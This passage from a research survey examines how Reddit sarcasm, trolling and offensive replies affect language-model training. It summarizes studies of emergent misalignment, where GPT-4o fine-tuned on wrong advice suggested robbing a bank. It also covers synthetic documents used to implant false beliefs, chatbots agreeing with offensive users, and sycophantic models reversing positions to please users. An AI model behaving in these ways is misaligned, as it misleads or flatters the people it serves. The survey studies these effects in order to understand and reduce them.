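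An experiment with artificial labels suggests that their position matters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people made-up aliases. They trained a model on questions and answers about the aliases, along with statements of who each alias was, using one random string to tag true statements and another to tag false ones. When they then trained the model on new statements, it learned more from those with the tag for true statements. With the tag at the end of the statement, this effect vanished on one test and was weaker on another. Even with the tag first, the effect was small, and a forum's name is a much less reliable sign of sincerity than these tags were of truth.

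### How much sarcasm Reddit contains

In *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017) present SARC, the largest collection of marked sarcasm. They built it from Reddit comments posted between January 2009 and April 2017, and counted a comment as sarcastic if its author had ended it with "/s". They kept only comments by people who had used the mark that month or earlier, since someone who doesn't know the convention would leave sarcasm unmarked. They also dropped every reply in the thread below a sarcastic comment, because people often answer sarcasm with more sarcasm and don't mark it.

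The corpus has 533 million comments, of which 1.34 million (0.25%) are marked as sarcastic. To estimate the error rates, Khodak and colleagues read 500 marked and 500 unmarked comments in context. About 1% of the marked comments were not sarcastic, and about 2% of the unmarked ones clearly were.

The second error rate applies to a far larger group than the first. Two percent of the unmarked comments is more than 10 million, so the corpus probably contains about eight times as much unmarked sarcasm as marked sarcasm. This estimate is rough because it is based on about ten comments, but it suggests that deleting every comment with "/s" would leave most of the sarcasm in place, with no mark to identify it.

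Sarcasm was less common in well-moderated or specialised subreddits, such as those on science and a fantasy series, than in controversial ones with looser moderation. In another collection, of internet arguments, annotators judged 12% of the examples sarcastic.

Khodak and colleagues then tested how well people and simple programs could tell which of two replies to the same message had been marked as sarcastic.

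| Judge | All subreddits | Politics subreddit |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Program that counts pairs of words | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| One person, on average | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| Majority vote of five people | 92.0% | 85.0% |

The people saw the whole conversation, while the program was given only the replies and relied on words such as "obviously", "clearly" and "totally", which were more common in sarcastic comments. Even with the context, a single person was wrong almost one time in five. Combining the five people's votes helped more on the full range of subreddits, perhaps because at least some of them knew each subject. Each test had 100 pairs, so part of that difference could be chance.

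Choosing between two replies is also easier than finding sarcasm in a thread, where there may be one sarcastic reply among many. On the thread version of the politics test, the best program had an F1 score of 27 out of 100, compared with 10 for guessing. F1 is high only if a program finds most of the sarcastic replies and most of the replies it flags are sarcastic.

### How well large models recognise it

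*Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) tested OpenAI and Meta models on SARC's politics comments. Without special training, the best model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was right about 70% of the time. Most of the simpler programs earlier researchers trained for the task did better.

Newer models can do far better on at least some material. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) introduces ContentBench, which tests how well models label posts for researchers and includes a set of sarcastic posts chosen to be difficult.

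| Model | Difficult sarcastic posts recognised | Cost to label 50,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | $5.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | $2.39 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.0% | $5.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0% | $1.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.8% | $2.31 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4.6% | $0.98 |

Stronger large models released since then can recognise this kind of sarcasm. The result doesn't apply directly to SARC, where the author's own label counts as correct even if the joke depends on that day's news or an old quarrel between two users. The low scores are also a reason to test a cheap model before using it to clean training data.

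Language models have trouble recognising deadpan sarcasm, which uses a flat tone and no exaggeration. *Sarc7* (2025) tests models on sorting remarks into seven types of sarcasm or marking them as sincere. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mislabelled a deadpan remark, they most often called it sincere. Claude, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 also made the opposite error, most often choosing "deadpan" when they mislabelled a sincere remark.

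### Using a troll's other messages

A troll's message can look sincere on its own, but the same person's other messages may show that it isn't. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* at Meta, whose public chatbot BlenderBot 3 was meant to learn from its users. Crowd workers judged 31% of a sample of users' messages to be poor, for example because they were off topic, nonsensical or rude. About 42% of the poor messages, or 13% of the whole sample, were rude or inappropriate.

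In a controlled test, Ju and colleagues trained a program to recognise unsafe messages, using examples supposedly labelled by users, half of whom were trolls. The table gives the program's error rate on correctly labelled messages after different kinds of filtering.

| Filtering before training | Trolls who usually reverse the labels | Trolls who send only unsafe messages and label them safe |
|---|---|---|
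| None | 31% | 21% |
| Judge each message alone | 19% | 31% |
| Judge the user, then each message | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all trolling perfectly | 8% | 5% |

Checking each user's record worked best against the first group, but both filters did more harm than good against the second. Forum data is closer to the second case, because every comment in it counts as a correct reply, sincere or not. Still, Ju and colleagues found that an existing safety classifier identified poor messages among real BlenderBot 3 messages more accurately when they combined each message's score with the average score of the same user's other messages.

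Reddit comments come with usernames, so developers could do the same before discarding the names. However, a safety classifier is better suited to finding abuse than polite, deliberately bad advice. Removing all of a user's comments also removes the sincere ones, and many people who joke in one thread give careful answers in another.

### Sarcasm inside a trained model

The most direct evidence that models represent sarcastic advice internally comes from OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly elsewhere. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic questions with wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme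 when asked for quick ways to make money.

The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They strengthened these one at a time in the original GPT-4o to see which made it misbehave, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

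The strongest of the ten features was "toxic persona", which activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Six of the other nine relate to sarcasm, the first three listed below directly and the other three more loosely.

| Feature | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic remarks that a writer reports |
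| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
| "What not to do" | Descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| Understatement | Accounts that play down something important |
| Scathing review | Contemptuous reviews |

The first feature activates strongly on a web page with advice to solve global warming by ignoring it. In chat logs, the first three features activate most strongly on instructions to be sarcastic.

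Strengthening the "sarcasm and satire" feature made the model give more factually wrong answers, and "sarcasm in fiction" had the strongest influence on absurd answers. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to activate both features, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the "understatement" feature.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the ones who would give such answers. If so, training on bad advice that looks sincere might, among other effects, make a model more like a sarcastic writer. The experiments used wrong answers from GPT-4o and did not vary the amount of sarcasm in pretraining, so they don't show that sarcastic forum comments make models behave badly.

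When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on human-written text, including flawed answers to questions on many subjects, misalignment stayed below 1% unless the model also became incoherent. The "toxic persona" feature was not very active either. Some of the flagged answers read like forum jokes. A model trained on harmless Python code gave polite advice about a neighbour who kept walking on the lawn, then suggested urinating on the grass every morning to assert dominance.

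In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice strengthened sarcasm features in all four. The researchers also ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated a feature. The top documents for sarcasm covered very different subjects but shared a tone of irony, mockery or cynical criticism, so a filter that removes certain topics would miss much of this text.

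Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the top documents for 23 features that had caused misbehaviour. The training strengthened the feature in 21 cases, so text written by people can move a model in these directions. For three of the features, they also turned the documents into questions and answers and tested the models' behaviour. When the answers kept the original human content, the most misaligned model gave misaligned responses 4.6% of the time and incoherent responses 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers inspired by the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4%, with incoherence below 10%. They did not report a separate behavioural test for sarcastic documents, so it is still unknown whether a large amount of forum sarcasm would change a model's behaviour.

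### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google added AI Overviews, summaries written by a model, to its search results. Fortune (2024) reported that one recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce. 404 Media traced the idea to an 11-year-old Reddit comment.

The joke about glue reached Google's AI-generated answer through search, though people often cite it as an example of what Reddit data does to a model. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, Google blamed sarcastic or "troll-y" forum content that had appeared in the overviews. Another overview recommended eating rocks. Google explained that few serious pages discuss eating rocks, so the system had used a satirical article republished by a geological software company. 9to5Google later reported that the glue advice had returned, this time sourced from news stories about the original mistake.

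The incident is therefore not evidence of what the model learned from forum comments in training. Removing the glue joke from the training data would still have left it in the search results, where the model needed to recognise it as a joke.

### Removing or keeping insincere replies

A model that has never encountered sarcasm would also misread its users. It might respond to "Great, another update that deleted my files" by saying it is glad the update went well. Pretraining on forum sarcasm, including replies from people who got the joke or missed it, is one way to teach a model what such remarks mean.

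Developers have good reason to remove joke answers, since a model trained on them could recommend maple syrup for a bike chain. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Labelling the 3.68 billion Reddit comments that Henderson and colleagues counted would cost about $375,000 at the ContentBench price for Gemini 2.5 Flash, if the comments were of similar length and the model read each one alone. Including the context of each comment would cost more.

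Because sarcasm is rare, even a fairly accurate filter can remove more sincere comments than sarcastic ones. If 2% of comments are sarcastic and a filter catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of sincere comments, it would remove about two sarcastic comments and five sincere ones out of every 100. The sincere ones would probably include blunt or unusual remarks that only sound sarcastic.

Developers can instead keep the text and put a label in front of it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways to train a model using automatic scores for how acceptable each text is. The best method trained the model to predict text given its score, so that a developer could later request acceptable text. The model kept its performance on other tasks and followed the preferences much better than a model that first learned to imitate everything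 and was then corrected with further training. The researchers did not score sarcasm, and the method depends on the accuracy of the classifier that assigns the labels.

A label may also fail to stop a model from absorbing a false claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They put a neutral tag in front of each document and mixed in ordinary web pages, which kept the model from raising the claim in unrelated conversations. The model still used the claim when the subject came up, and mostly continued to do so even after being told that its fine-tuning had contained something false. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, were easier to dislodge. Plausible jokes may therefore do more harm than absurd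 ones, although few jokes are supported by as many as 40,000 documents.

Developers can treat sarcasm differently at each stage of training. In pretraining, a model can learn to recognise sarcasm, ideally with the forum's name or a label in front of the text. In fine-tuning, developers can keep a sarcastic message in the context and train the model to reply sincerely. Fine-tuning sets can be small enough for people to check by hand, as Meta's researchers did with Reddit answers for a model called LIMA. An insult that its writer calls a joke needs separate treatment, because it can hurt the recipient whatever the writer meant.

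## Hostile and prejudiced replies

Dialogue models can be hostile or prejudiced in three ways. A model may be offensive without provocation, agree with an offensive user, or treat groups of people differently.

| Fault | Message | Reply | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovoked offence | "I burnt the rice again." | "You're useless." | The reply alone |
| Agreement with offence | "People from that town are all thieves." | "I know, right?" | The reply read with the message |
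| Unequal treatment | Two users ask how to rent a van, and one mentions being Muslim | One gets directions and the other gets a suspicious question | A comparison of the two replies |

### Offence without provocation

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had models continue 2,000 conversations from Reddit and 2,000 from ConvAI2, a set of chats in which crowd workers play characters. They then used a classifier to detect offensive replies and a word list to catch obvious swearing.

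| Who wrote the replies | Reddit: classifier flags the reply | Reddit: reply contains a listed word | ConvAI2: classifier flags the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.5% | 8.8% | 3.9% |
| Blender before fine-tuning (Reddit only) | 19.3% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Blender | 10.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| DialoGPT | 21.4% | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-2 | 8.0% | 5.7% | 2.4% |

When the model trained only on Reddit replied to crowd workers in polite conversations, the classifier flagged its replies about twice as often as the workers' own. Fine-tuning on crowdsourced chats removed most of this. DialoGPT rarely produced swear words, because its developers had used a blocklist and left out offensive subreddits, but the classifier flagged its replies to Reddit conversations more often than any other model's. The classifier makes mistakes, and reply length affects the results. When the researchers forced DialoGPT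 to write at least 20 tokens, the share of its replies that were flagged fell to 10.0% on Reddit and rose to 7.9% on ConvAI2.

A low rate per reply can still mean frequent trouble for users. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test, takes 25 continuations of each prompt and reports how often at least one is toxic. If each has an independent probability p of being toxic, that chance is

$$1-(1-p)^{25}$$

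At Blender's rate of 1.8%, more than a third of such sets would contain a toxic reply.

An experiment with Twitter data suggests that models learn hostility from the replies they train on. In *Nice Try, Kiddo*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied ad hominem replies, which attack the writer instead of the argument. They collected 14,585 pairs of posts and replies about Black Lives Matter, MeToo, veganism and working from home, and fine-tuned a separate copy of DialoGPT on the human replies to each topic. Copies trained on topics with more personal attacks produced more personal attacks on every topic. The copy trained on replies about working from home produced fewer attacks than the original DialoGPT. In one example, someone joked about giving up birthday presents to afford a better chair for video calls, and the copy trained on Black Lives Matter replies generated a reply suggesting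 that the writer was trolling people for money.

### How Reddit users answer offensive comments

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often people and models agree with offensive comments. They took 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019, half from any subreddit and half from subreddits known for offensive talk. They drew half of the threads at random and chose the rest because a classifier labeled the last comment offensive. They then used DialoGPT and GPT-3 to each generate a reply to every thread.

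Five crowd workers read each thread. They marked every message as safe or offensive, meaning toxic, rude or disrespectful to a person or group. They also marked whether each message agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards every earlier one. A message counted as offensive or agreeing if at least two workers marked it that way.

About 42% of users' replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. The workers who labeled the replies often disagreed about stance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22), but their combined labels closely matched those of a careful annotator on 40 threads. Baheti and colleagues then ran classifiers over 5 million threads and found a threefold difference in agreement in each of six months. This second result is weaker than its size suggests because the stance classifier often missed agreement or reported it where there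 was none. Its predictions were also uncertain for 27% of replies to offensive comments, but only 9% of replies to safe ones.

The researchers suggest that people who disagree with an offensive comment tend to stay silent. Let a be the share of readers who agree, and let r₁ and r₂ be the chances that a reader who agrees and one who doesn't will reply. The share of replies that agree is then

$$\frac{a\,r_1}{a\,r_1+(1-a)\,r_2}$$

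Suppose 1,000 people read an insult and only 100 agree with it. If 8 of those 100 reply, along with 11 of the other 900, then 8 of the 19 replies (42%) agree with the insult, although only 10% of the readers do. A model trained on the thread gets no data from the 889 people who were put off and didn't reply.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Doing so would require knowing what silent readers thought. Readers of a hostile subreddit may also share its views. Not all of the agreement is prejudice, however. The annotation form includes a thread about an Alabama law that lets rapists keep parental rights. One user calls Alabama "a garbage state", and the form lists "people from a region" as the target. Someone who agrees with that user may be angry about the law and have nothing against Alabamians.

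Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, a weaker version of the pattern among users. Workers judged 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies offensive (9%) and 389 of GPT-3's (19%). GPT-3's prompt presented the task as continuing a Reddit thread, so its results partly measure how well it imitated Reddit users. About a quarter of DialoGPT's replies were also ungrammatical or implausible in context, which makes its stance harder to judge.

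### Why cleaning replies one at a time misses agreement

Whether a reply such as "I know, right?" is offensive depends on the message it answers. The reply contains nothing that a blocklist could catch, and no sign of offense for a classifier that reads it alone to detect. In the annotated threads, workers judged 91% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an earlier offensive comment to be offensive.

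Filtering DialoGPT's training data with a blocklist removed most of the swearing but left other kinds of offence. Baheti and colleagues checked offensive replies against a list of 378 bad words and phrases, and found matches in 66% of those by Reddit users, 40% of those by GPT-3 and 3% of those by DialoGPT.

A developer could instead discard the pair if either the message or the reply is offensive. This removes replies that agree with insults, but also replies that object to them. The model then has no examples of how to answer a hostile user. Dialogue models often copy what the user has just written, so Xu, Ju and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may repeat the insult. They also cite a 2015 finding that people used almost 30 times as much profanity with a chatbot as with another person, so a public chatbot will often receive offensive messages.

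Filtering cannot add objections that readers never wrote. In collecting training examples from their 5 million threads, Baheti and colleagues gathered about 75,000 replies that clearly agreed with the comment above but found only about 10,000 that clearly disagreed.

### Training a model not to agree

The same researchers tried to correct DialoGPT by fine-tuning it on threads labelled by their classifiers. They trained one version only on replies labelled both safe and neutral. They trained another on all replies except those that disagreed, with each reply's labels placed before it, and gave it the "safe" and "neutral" labels when it generated replies. Two annotators judged replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, and a third person settled their disagreements.

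| Model | Plausible | Agrees | Disagrees | Neutral | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% | 26.0% |
| Fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies | 77.2% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.4% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuned with labels | 84.0% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 22.8% |
| Blender | 91.2% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 13.6% |

Among the fine-tuned versions, the one trained on safe, neutral replies improved most. It gave 29% fewer offensive replies and agreed 19% less often, although the drop in agreement was four percentage points, which could be chance with 250 threads. Labels did not reduce agreement.

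Blender was the least offensive model but agreed with offensive comments most often. It usually wrote kind, empathetic replies and often began them with "I know right?" Training on polite conversation may teach a model to be pleasant to whoever is speaking, even someone who is insulting a third person. This is consistent with an automatic test of DialoGPT, in which agreement with offensive comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4% after fine-tuning on replies chosen only for being safe.

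None of these methods trained the model to object, because the researchers had excluded disagreeing replies, which were scarce. They counted a neutral reply as a success even if it was irrelevant. For example, when users in one thread insult a man named Blake, the model trained on neutral replies responds, "A true epic underdog story."

### Measuring prejudice against groups

Detecting unequal treatment requires comparing how a model handles different groups. *RedditBias* (Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) tested whether DialoGPT assigns a higher probability to a stereotype when it is about the group usually stereotyped than when it is about another group.

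The researchers first listed names for each group and stereotypes about it from sociological literature, such as the stereotype that Jews are greedy. They searched Reddit for comments that contained both, and annotators marked which comments, and which short phrases within them, expressed the stereotype. The researchers then swapped the group in each biased phrase, so "everyone knows jews are greedy" became "everyone knows christians are greedy", and compared the model's perplexity on the two versions. Consistently lower perplexity on the originals would indicate a stereotypical bias.

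| Groups compared | Comments annotated | Comments judged biased | Bias in DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews and Christians | 2,112 | 1,099 | Significant |
| Muslims and Christians | 1,802 | 1,159 | Significant |
| Women and men | 2,976 | 2,081 | Stereotypical direction, not significant |
| Black and white people | 3,000 | 2,620 | Opposite direction, not significant |
| LGBTQ and straight people | 1,983 | 1,119 | Opposite direction, not significant |

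The annotation counts do not measure how prejudiced Reddit is, because the researchers had searched for stereotypes. Barikeri and colleagues think that DialoGPT's blocklist removed much of the racist and homophobic text because such text tends to contain openly offensive words, while religious stereotypes often appear in mild language. They could not test this because they had no version of DialoGPT trained without the blocklist.

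Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of prejudice. A person wrote the original phrase and a program made the swapped one, so the original may read more naturally. A group's name may be more or less common on Reddit regardless of any stereotype. The test also does not show what the model would write to a Jewish or Muslim user.

The researchers tried four ways of removing the bias. Two of them made both religious biases insignificant, including the simplest, which fine-tunes the model on each biased phrase and a copy with the group swapped. This evens out the association by also training the model to insult Christians. Where DialoGPT had no significant bias to begin with, all four methods tended to create the reverse bias, for example by linking "criminal" with "caucasian". The debiased models mostly tracked users' booking requests as well as before, but two of the 20 fell from 94% to 69%.

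Sheng and colleagues studied prejudice by comparing replies on different topics. Both people and DialoGPT attacked the writer more often in replies about Black Lives Matter and MeToo than in replies about veganism, and least often in replies about working from home. Annotators labelled 300 of DialoGPT's replies per topic, and a reply could receive several labels. They marked 56 personal attacks for Black Lives Matter, 36 for MeToo, 28 for veganism and 15 for working from home. These counts don't measure how often DialoGPT attacks overall, because half of each sample consisted of replies with phrases such as "you are", which are common in attacks.

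The researchers included veganism because it is controversial but not tied to a marginalised group. This comparison helps, but some controversies make people angrier than others, so the difference may not come from prejudice alone. Whatever the cause, people who write about racism or sexual violence would get more personal attacks from such a model.

### What the remedies cost

Xu, Ju and colleagues compared many ways to reduce offensive replies from Blender. To test them, they paid crowd workers to provoke chatbots into giving such replies. This produced 5,784 conversations, and they kept some for training classifiers and 180 for a test. Other workers then said whether they would prefer a long conversation with the altered Blender or the ordinary one.

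| Change to Blender | Acceptable replies under provocation | Workers who prefer it to ordinary Blender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Instructed to avoid gendered words | 55.6% | 50% |
| Classifier for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Safety classifier trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, plus the topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% |

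The classifiers in the table check both the user's message and the model's draft reply. If either looks unsafe, the program proposes a randomly chosen topic instead. Only the topic classifier, when used alone, made the model significantly less engaging. It covered politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, sex and dating, and changed the subject in 8% of replies during ordinary chats, compared with 0.3% for the safety classifier trained on provocations. A topic classifier can avoid some offensive exchanges, but it also changes the subject when someone wants to talk about their faith or an illness.

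Training a model to change the subject itself makes a separate classifier unnecessary, which matters when developers release the model for others to run. Xu, Ju and colleagues replaced the target reply with a new topic wherever the original exchange was unsafe. The resulting model rarely changed the subject in chats between crowd workers, but did so 66% of the time when given Reddit conversations. A version trained this way from the start changed the subject in 97% of Reddit conversations, so it was safe there mainly because it rarely responded to what people had said.

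Blocking words during generation only slightly reduced the share of Blender's replies to Reddit that the classifier flagged, from 10.0% to 9.1% with one word list and 7.9% with another. The effect was small because the model could still write offensive replies with permitted words.

Filtering the training data reduced flagged replies more. In a smaller model, removing every example with an unsafe message or reply kept 70% of the data and cut flagged replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing all comments by authors who were often offensive kept only 30% of the data and cut flagged replies only to 11.1%, evidently because many Reddit users who are usually polite occasionally write something offensive. After fine-tuning on crowdsourced chats, the two filtered models were about equal, at 6.8% and 6.4%.

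DialoGPT's results suggest that leaving out whole subreddits is not enough either. Only 53% of its replies were acceptable under provocation.

Labels placed before the reply can help with offensiveness as well as sarcasm. In a smaller model trained from scratch, requesting safe replies cut the share of flagged replies from 16.1% to 6.1%. Style labels also worked, with 3.8% of replies flagged when the label was "calm" and 86% when it was "cruel". But under provocation, the calm version did no better than the same model with no style requested. Anyone with access to the labels can also easily request cruel replies.

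### Whose writing the filters remove

Filters remove more text from some groups of writers than from others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages cleaned with a blocklist. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages that a program estimated to be in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

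In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) checked the same kind of dialect estimate by hand. Native speakers found no features of African American Language in more than half of the sampled pages that the program had assigned to it. Many were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% therefore partly describes pages about Black culture as well as pages in the dialect. But the disparity is large. Deas and colleagues found that the blocklist removed 37% of the pages assigned to the dialect, compared with about 8% of all pages.

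Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists, but most are still more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. Deas and colleagues found this in 13 of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters they ran on web text. After filtering, the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of the training corpora they examined.

The blocklist also leaves offensive text behind. The native speakers judged about 29% of the remaining African American texts in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, often because the texts contained a swear word disguised with asterisks or a changed spelling. But the speakers disagreed a good deal about what was inappropriate.

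Excluding subreddits with many offensive threads can remove comments by the people the exclusion is meant to protect. Baheti and colleagues used a classifier to find such subreddits, and the ten they picked include r/islam, r/lgbt and r/TwoXChromosomes, a forum for women. Members may be quoting abuse, answering it or receiving it from visitors. A developer who excluded subreddits by the same count would lose many conversations in which Muslims, gay people and women speak for themselves.

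Correcting a model after pretraining can have similar effects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that models made less toxic also became less useful on African American English and on text that mentions minority groups. They trace this to datasets in which dialect words and group names often occur in examples labelled toxic, so a program learns to treat those words as signs of toxicity.

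A model can be trained on more dialect without writing in dialect itself. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A developer could keep dialect in the context, where it helps the model understand users, and choose the replies separately.

### Leaving some toxic text in

Removing toxic text from the training data may also make a model's toxicity harder to control later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity poorly and mixes it up with other concepts.

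A network represents a concept as a direction in a space of numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers measure the overlap for concept i as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a direction of length one. At zero, a developer could suppress the concept without disturbing any other. At one, it shares its line with another concept, and suppressing it would damage both. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, overlap for a rare kind of sequence fell as the researchers added more examples of it.

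They then trained copies of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two copies on each mixture, each on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

They used steering to suppress toxicity, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, as scored by Google's Perspective API, for two sets of 3,000 prompts. The last column gives the average loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

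| Training text and correction | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Clean, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
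| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan text made the model more toxic before any correction. Weak steering then made that model much less toxic than the clean one, with almost no loss in performance on ordinary text. The 4chan model had the same advantage after preference training, which is closer to what developers of assistants use, but its advantage after ordinary fine-tuning was only about two points.

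Strongly steered text scored 2.6 for toxicity, but steering also made the model a much worse language model. Its loss of 3.23 corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, compared with 13 for the clean model. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data and rose at higher shares. Li, Chen and colleagues say that developers would have to find the best share by experiment.

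The study is also limited as evidence about forum data because it used one small model size and an extreme forum, and scored the results automatically. It measured the toxicity of continuations, so it does not show whether toxic pretraining text makes a model less likely to agree with an offensive user or to treat groups unequally. A developer who releases the model without correction would be releasing the most toxic version.

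*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about AI systems behaving well improved models more than removing discussion of AI systems behaving badly. It still recommends considering filters for especially harmful examples.

### Agreement in current models

The rates of offensive replies from DialoGPT, Blender and GPT-3 are a poor guide to the replies people get today. The tendency to agree has persisted in a different form. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that three models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, agreed with users' opinions far less than the first ChatGPT model did and took a neutral position much more often, as the corrected DialoGPT did.

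Models also criticize an opinion less when they reply to the person who holds it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested this on posts from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion. When asked for an independent judgment, models partly agreed with 67% of the posts on average and disagreed with 14%. In replies to the user, disagreement often became partial agreement, and partial agreement often became full agreement or no position.

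In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models for everyday advice and found that they reversed their first position to suit the user in 5% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. More capable models did so less. Across 14 models, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. These studies cover opinions and advice, so they do not show how often a current model would agree with an insult to a group.

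Forum comments are probably not the main source of this agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested two open models at successive stages of training, using Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. After pretraining, SmolLM3 validated the poster in 14% of its usable replies and OLMo 3 in 20%. After fine-tuning on examples of good answers, the figures were 62% and 74%. The early figures are less certain because only about a third of SmolLM3's replies and 15% of OLMo 3's were usable, but that probably doesn't explain so large an increase.

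## Who writes the comments, and which ones get copied

A comment goes through several stages of selection before it reaches a training set. Someone has to use the site and decide to comment, and the subreddit's moderators have to leave the comment up. Some developers then keep only comments with enough votes, and all developers are limited to what they can legally or technically copy.

These stages multiply. Suppose group g makes up a share n of the population, a share u of the group uses the site, each user writes c comments on average, and a share k of those comments gets into the corpus. The group's share of the corpus is then

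$$\frac{n_g\,u_g\,c_g\,k_g}{\sum_h n_h\,u_h\,c_h\,k_h}$$

where the sum covers all the groups. Moderate differences at each stage can therefore add up to a very lopsided corpus.

### Who uses Reddit and who writes there

*Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 US adults. The survey found that 26% use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, although Pew changed its survey method in between. Adults under 30 are far more likely to use it than older adults, men are more likely than women, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans. About 40% of people with a college degree use Reddit, compared with 28% of those with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less.

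Suppose two groups are the same size, and 40% of the first and 15% of the second use Reddit. If users in both groups comment equally often, the first group writes 73% of their combined comments. If the first group's users comment twice as often as the second's, it writes 84%.

Survey estimates of Reddit use vary widely. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* reports that 45% of adults used Reddit in the summer of 2025, which differs from Pew's figure by much more than sampling error can explain. Almost half of Pew's respondents answered on paper, while Verasight recruits its panel partly by text message and online targeting, which may bring in more people who spend a lot of time online. Both surveys count people who only read Reddit, so neither shows who writes the comments.

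In the training set that Al-Rfou and colleagues built for their reply-ranking network, 400,000 frequent contributors wrote at least 26% of the comments collected, or almost 1,400 each. Their true share is probably higher, because the researchers skipped the longest threads.

Next-token training doesn't adjust for how many comments each person wrote, so someone who posts 1,000 times has 1,000 times as many chances to influence the model as someone who posts once, and someone who only reads has none.

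### Moderators and voters

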